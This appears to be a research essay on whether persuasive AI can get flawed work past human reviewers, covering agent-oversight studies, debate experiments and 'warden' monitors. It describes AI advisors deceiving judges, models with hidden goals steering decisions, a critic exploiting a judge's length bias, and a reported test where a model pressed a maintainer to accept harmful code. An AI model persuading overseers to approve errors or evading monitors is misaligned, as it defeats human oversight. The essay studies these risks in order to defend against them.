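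AI has had more success persuading voters who agreed to talk to it. In a Nature study that both Simon and Tadepalli cite, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported a leading candidate in a US, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed their preferences more than political ads typically do. The sceptics therefore have good evidence that AI struggles to reach people, but much less evidence about its effect on people who listen.

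### Attention, trust and prior beliefs

Reviewers have to open the work they review, so they don't present the biggest obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe, which is that people can ignore a text message. If a chatbot reached everyone instead of 1.7% of people, the average shift in the earlier calculation would be 12.9 points instead of 0.2.

Inattention protects voters from persuasion, because a voter who ignores a message keeps their old opinion. But a reviewer who barely reads a piece of work still has to accept or reject it, so they depend more on first impressions. Accepting also usually takes less effort, because a rejection needs a reason.

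Voters also have good reason to distrust a chatbot that a candidate has set up to win their vote, and many of them dislike AI in general. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a May 2026 survey by Siena University and The New York Times in which 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good. Reviewers may be less suspicious of a tool that they or their employer chose, especially if it has usually worked well. But because their job is to look for mistakes, they may be more critical than volunteers in a political experiment.

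Prior beliefs probably protect reviewers from persuasion less than they protect voters, because reviewers often have no opinion about the work before they see it. They also have no political identity to defend, and accepting the result won't put them at odds with their friends. If Tadepalli is right that volunteers are easy to persuade because they don't hold their views strongly, many reviewers should be at least as easy to persuade for the same reason.

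### What people miss when they check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent. The agent browses the web, runs code and handles files, and its interface shows a trace, which is a record of its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The researchers did not tell the agent to be persuasive, so the studies show how people deal with its ordinary mistakes.

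In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common mistake, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

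In another task, participants asked the agent to add a pizza to an online shopping cart. It failed in only one of nine attempts, where the participant had also asked for two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

Some people noticed a problem and accepted the result anyway. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it. Another had asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably good enough. That may have been sensible, but it shows that reviewers can lower their standards to fit the result.

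The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A cited summary linked statements in a short text to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants decided whether each answer was correct, or could say they had too little information to confirm it. They had access to the full trace throughout.

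| Presentation | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People judged correct answers much more reliably than wrong ones with every presentation. The differences between presentations are only a rough guide, because each used its own three tasks.

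When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others were reassured by seeing supporting evidence. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. Participants were least accurate on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process.

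For the third study, the researchers made a new interface that added the specification to the full trace and linked the two, then compared it with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original.

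The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, a false approval rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original interface. With only 48 judgments of wrong answers across both interfaces, the actual false approval rate could be from about 33% to 60%.

The new interface also made people more confident in their mistakes. When they approved a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the original interface. The increase was barely statistically significant. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as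 complete also got a green check mark.

### Expertise and the chance to check

Reviewers should be harder to persuade than volunteers in a political experiment, because they often know more about the work than the volunteers know about the policies. The agent studies do not test this well. Their participants knew about agents, but comparing ticket prices takes no specialist knowledge. Participants made most of their mistakes by overlooking a detail rather than misunderstanding it. An expert who skips the faulty step will also miss the error, although experts may have a better idea of where to look.

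The clearest reason to expect reviewers to resist persuasion better than voters or volunteers is that they can check the work. In the third study, participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use a web browser freely, and many repeated the task themselves. Participants still approved nearly half of the wrong answers. They often checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

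Some of the agent's work was hard to check. One participant could verify individual facts but could not tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Others said they would put in less effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so participants may have checked more carefully in the study than they usually would.

A convincing answer can also discourage people from checking it. Several participants in the first study looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely or wrong. If a wrong answer looked right throughout, they would have no reason to open the trace. Persuasion could then raise the false approval rate by keeping reviewers from looking for evidence of the error.

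### Repeated contact and fading effects

Most volunteers in persuasion experiments have a single conversation, while a reviewer may check the same model's work every day for months. That experience could make reviewers harder to persuade. Participants in the first study expected that with more time they would learn what the agent could do and where to focus their checks. But a long run of good work can also make reviewers less careful. The studies can't show which effect is stronger, because each session lasted an hour.

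An approval takes effect at once, so the fading of persuasion helps only if someone looks at the work again before it causes harm. A software team can reverse a change a month later, for example, but a developer who has trained a reward model on a mistaken rating would have to find the rating, remove it and retrain the model.

### Testing working reviewers

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 unsuccessfully pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, surveyed eight experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The experts disagreed about how well persuasion would work in such settings.

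To settle the question, researchers would need to study people who review AI work as part of their job, with their usual tools and at their usual pace. They could plant known mistakes in a small share of the work and remove them before anyone used it. Each piece of work would come with no explanation, or with one written by an older model, a newer model or a model trained to win approval. Researchers would assign these conditions at random and leave the work unchanged, so that any difference in approval came from the explanation. They would also need to include correct work, since a good explanation might help reviewers recognise it.

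Reviewers would have to agree in advance to the use of planted mistakes, and knowing about it could make them more careful. Keeping the mistakes rare would reduce this problem. Suppose reviewers approve 30% of planted mistakes with one kind of explanation and 40% with another. Researchers would need about 360 planted mistakes for each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,440 for all four conditions. If 100 reviewers each saw one planted mistake a day, this would take about three working weeks. It would take longer if some reviewers were much easier to persuade than others.

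Running the study for several months would show whether experience makes reviewers more or less careful. Researchers could tell half the reviewers about the planted mistakes they had approved and compare their later decisions with those of the other half.

Researchers could also test the same models in a standard experiment on political opinions. If the models that changed more opinions also got more incorrect work past reviewers, developers could use political persuasiveness as an early warning of problems with oversight. If there were no such relationship across a dozen or more models, developers could learn little about the reliability of their reviewers from further growth in political persuasiveness.

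## Do debate and other aids help people judge correctly?

Planted mistakes could show how often reviewers approve wrong work, but developers also need ways to reduce these errors. Debate is the best-studied aid. People have generally judged more accurately after a debate between two persuaders than after hearing from a single advisor. Several experiments suggest that greater persuasive skill makes debates more informative and single advisors less so, although most of this evidence comes from AI judges.

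### Debates between people

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first positive result on a realistic task in 2023. Its 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as persuaders and judges on hard questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The persuaders had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short, software-verified quotations. When a persuader worked alone, the answer they defended was chosen at random, so they were wrong half the time.

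Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the single-advisor sessions. Advisors who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the single-advisor sessions.

The researchers then repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 as the persuader. It argued less well than the people had and often repeated quotations it had already used. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% of the time when it was the only advisor. With skilled people instead of GPT-4, accuracy was 6 points higher in debates and 6 points lower with a single advisor, though either difference could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that GPT-4 deceived judges less often. When it defended a wrong answer, it deceived them 13% of the time, about a third as often as people did.

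The judges' mistakes suggest why greater skill could have opposite effects in debate and with a single advisor. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single advisor, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest advisor, and a more skilled advisor would probably hide it better. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the honest debater missed or misused important evidence. A more skilled debater would do this less often, but its dishonest opponent would also be more skilled.

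### What happens when persuaders improve

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI persuaders. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% with a single advisor and 60% without any help.

The researchers also varied persuasive skill, but only with AI judges. They made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. The judge chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as single advisors did.

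To explain the result for debates, Khan and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess. One rating was for defending right answers and the other for defending wrong ones. If A is the first rating minus the second, the predicted accuracy when two copies of a model debate each other is:

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

When both sides have the same rating, the judge does no better than chance. A lead of 100 points for the honest side gives 64% accuracy, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. If both ratings rise by the same amount, accuracy stays the same, so extra skill improves accuracy only if the honest side gains more from it, as it did in these debates.

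With a single advisor, selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made their models good at arguing for correct answers, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the persuader itself. They had a model with 8 billion parameters debate copies of itself and rewarded it according to an AI judge's confidence in its side. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When they trained the same model as a single advisor, it convinced the judge in about half of cases, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

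The two kinds of training also led to different behavior. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained advisor seemed to quote less, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with another (a correlation of 0.98). For advisors the correlation was only 0.51, possibly because the advisor learned what worked on one particular judge.

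The largest early study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), found a weaker effect of debaters' skill. It tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single advisor on every type of task, but stronger debaters made them only slightly more accurate, mostly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

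| Judges and change in skill | Accuracy after debates | Accuracy with a single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| People, with skilled humans replacing GPT-4 | 78% to 84% | 80% to 74% |
| AI, with arguments selected for persuasiveness | Rose | Fell |
| AI, with a model trained to persuade | Rose by 4 points | No clear change |
| AI, with stronger models on nine tasks | Rose slightly | Not varied |

Ordinary review resembles the single-advisor set-up. In these experiments, a more persuasive single advisor never made judges more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate.

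One weakness of this comparison is that experimenters made the advisor defend a wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant normally defends the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the advisor defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task. In these cases, the judge was no better at catching the advisor's mistakes, and was as likely to believe the advisor when it was wrong as when it was right.

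People may have the same difficulty. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI advisor. Arguing for the truth made the advisor more persuasive only when the person was already confident in their own answer.

### More information or better rebuttals

The original case for debate was that a lie is easier to refute than to defend. However, a debate also gives the judge arguments for both answers, which could help even if neither side rebuts the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by changing what the AI judge saw:

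| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One advisor | 68% |
| An advisor for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both advisors' speeches together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points gained came without any rebuttal. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Developers might therefore get most of the benefit by asking a model to make the best case for each possible answer. But the debates may have been too short, or the debaters too weak, for rebuttal to matter. For the same reason, these debates are a poor test of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even an honest opponent cannot locate.

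Hiding the story from the judge also made debate look more useful than it might be in practice. The stories in the 2023 experiment were about 28,000 characters long, short enough for a person to read in roughly 20 minutes. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges that could read the text themselves did better than judges that saw only a debate. On tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

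Hiding the text from judges is partly realistic, since a real reviewer may be unable to read a million lines of code. But the judges also had certified quotations, and Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Many kinds of work, such as research plans and legal strategies, don't provide such firm evidence for settling a debate.

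### Human judges with strong beliefs and newer models

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks work, instead of an obscure science-fiction story, about which few people have firm opinions. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. Each person judged a claim, questioned either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or a single one, and judged the claim again.

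Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single advisor fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with a single advisor. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

A single advisor did the most damage when it argued against people who were already right. Only 49.3% of them kept their correct answer, and only 39.5% of those with mainstream views did. Some people also abandoned correct answers after debates, but less often. People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-advisor sessions.

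*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a more recent persuader, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. The model had no secret text but knew more than the participants did. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they questioned a single advisor.

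Debate corrected many false beliefs, and the increase in accuracy is statistically significant, but people still ended up only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups also started at different levels of accuracy. With roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers counted the votes of small groups and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

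The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The earlier finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate came mostly from AI judges, so it may not hold for people. Neither the COVID-19 study nor Carro and colleagues tested whether it does, because each used only one model as the persuader.

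### What debate costs

Debate can also lead reviewers to reject good work, and the COVID-19 results allow an estimate of how often. People ended up agreeing with the single advisor about 84% of the time when it was right and about 63% of the time when it was wrong. In debates, the right answer won 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and reviewers behave as the participants in that study did:

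| Set-up | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Errors among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single advisor | 755 of 900 | 63 of 100 | 7.7% |
| Debate | 631 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 4.5% |

Debate halves the number of approved errors, but reviewers also reject about 125 more correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the work, since rechecking 125 answers takes little effort if they are short summaries and a lot if they are large software changes. These figures are only a guide, because reviewers who expected 90% of answers to be correct would probably approve more answers, both correct and incorrect.

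Debates also take time. Judging a COVID-19 claim took about 11 minutes, far longer than most raters could spend on one comparison. Developers could reserve debates for release decisions and other high-stakes work, or use AI judges for routine training.

A further risk of using debate in training is that the critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without criticism, the judge's approval rose while the solutions got worse. With criticism, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held up much better. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

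In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that ordinary debate demands too much of the judge. It proposes a less adversarial method, which breaks a disagreement into simpler points that a weak judge can check.

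### Whether debate holds up against stronger models

Evidence on future models comes mainly from games between AI systems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseer and the overseen model become more capable. In its debate game, more capable judges did better, while the deceptive side did about equally well regardless of its capability. This is encouraging, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the wider results as showing that debate did best of the four games for a given gap in ability, but that every game's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

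Researchers could test whether debate keeps working for people by giving similar groups of judges the same questions, with debaters from several generations of models. They should include debaters trained to win, because a model that is only instructed to defend a wrong answer may not use its best tactics. Other groups would hear from a single advisor or answer alone. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 85% would take about 900 independent judgments per set-up, more than any of the human studies collected.

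If people's accuracy held steady or rose with each generation of AI debaters but fell with single advisors, that would be strong evidence for organising review around debate. If it fell with both, adding a second AI would at best slow the decline.

### An AI that warns the reviewer

A second AI could also watch the conversation and warn the person about manipulation, without arguing for another answer. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a warden. The warden reads each exchange and can send the person a private message, but it cannot block or change what the other AI writes.

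Their 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI's help: hiring a job candidate, giving a coding agent access to files, choosing a business strategy and picking an investment fund. In two of these, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than the model it was watching (Gemini 3 Flash).

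The warden reduced the AI's success by 38 to 45 points in decisions about file access, strategy and investment. In hiring decisions the reduction was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden's main drawback was false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, the warden made people 8.6 points less likely to make the choice that suited the task. In hiring, it often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person.

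If a good choice prevented by a false alarm is as costly as a successful manipulation, the warden is worth using only when at least 20% of conversations are manipulative:

8.6 / (8.6 + 35.0) ≈ 20%

If a successful manipulation does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for decisions about file permissions or model releases than for everyday questions.

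A warden that looks for manipulation may miss honest mistakes, such as the AI agent's guess at a ticket price. To be useful to reviewers, a warden would have to check the agent's work as well as the conversation.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations with AI models in place of the human participants. Without a warden, the manipulating model succeeded 34.7% of the time. A weak warden reduced this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. The small difference between the two wardens suggests that a warden need not be as capable as the model it watches. But no single model was good at predicting people's decisions, so this finding needs to be tested with people.

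The manipulating models were told to pursue a hidden goal but were not trained to get past a warden. A fair test of future models would include that training. Researchers could keep the same warden and replace the manipulator with newer and better-trained models to see how quickly protection declines. They would also need to follow users for months, because people who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. It is still unclear whether people in the experiment responded to the warden's advice or just to the presence of a second AI.

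### Telling people when they were wrong

Immediate feedback can protect people from an advisor that is usually wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some people saw the correct answer after each conversation. They came to follow a consistently correct advisor 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, people followed the correct advisor 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

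Feedback is less useful against an advisor that is usually right. In the first experiment, an advisor that had been right four times in a row moved people strongly towards a false answer on the fifth question. An advisor that had been right only twice moved them about half as far. These figures come from only 24 and 21 people, respectively. A capable model would also have a good track record, so feedback would teach reviewers to trust it. That trust is sensible on average but leaves them exposed to the model's rare mistakes.

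Providing feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which is often what the reviewer was supposed to find out. Planted mistakes avoid this problem because the developer already knows where they are. To protect reviewers as models improve, feedback would have to show which kinds of work a model gets wrong, not just how often it is wrong. Researchers could test such feedback by checking whether reviewers catch more mistakes in the model's weak areas without rejecting more good work elsewhere.

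### Shorter and slower messages

In the contests with expert persuaders, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, though it still moved opinions by almost 10 points. Developers could set similar limits on the explanations that reviewers read, but nobody has yet tested whether this would reduce false approvals. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them, but the participants in their study were discussing public policy rather than auditing AI systems.

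Limiting length seems more promising for review than delaying replies. A delay between messages makes no difference to someone who reads a finished explanation, and in conversation the waiting adds up quickly. At 92 seconds per reply, the average delay in the contests, a reviewer who exchanged 50 messages a day with a model would spend about 77 minutes waiting.

Short explanations leave out useful information along with persuasive detail. A reviewer checking a complicated proof might need the missing details, and a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. One compromise would be a short explanation with links to the evidence, so reviewers could look up what they needed.

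To test whether limiting the length of an AI's explanations helps reviewers, researchers could give them identical work, some of it with planted mistakes, and either no explanation or one of 50, 150 or 300 words. A limit would be useful if it reduced approval of wrong work by more than it reduced approval of correct work. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether reviewers approve more mistakes at the same length, because a better model may choose its 50 words more persuasively.
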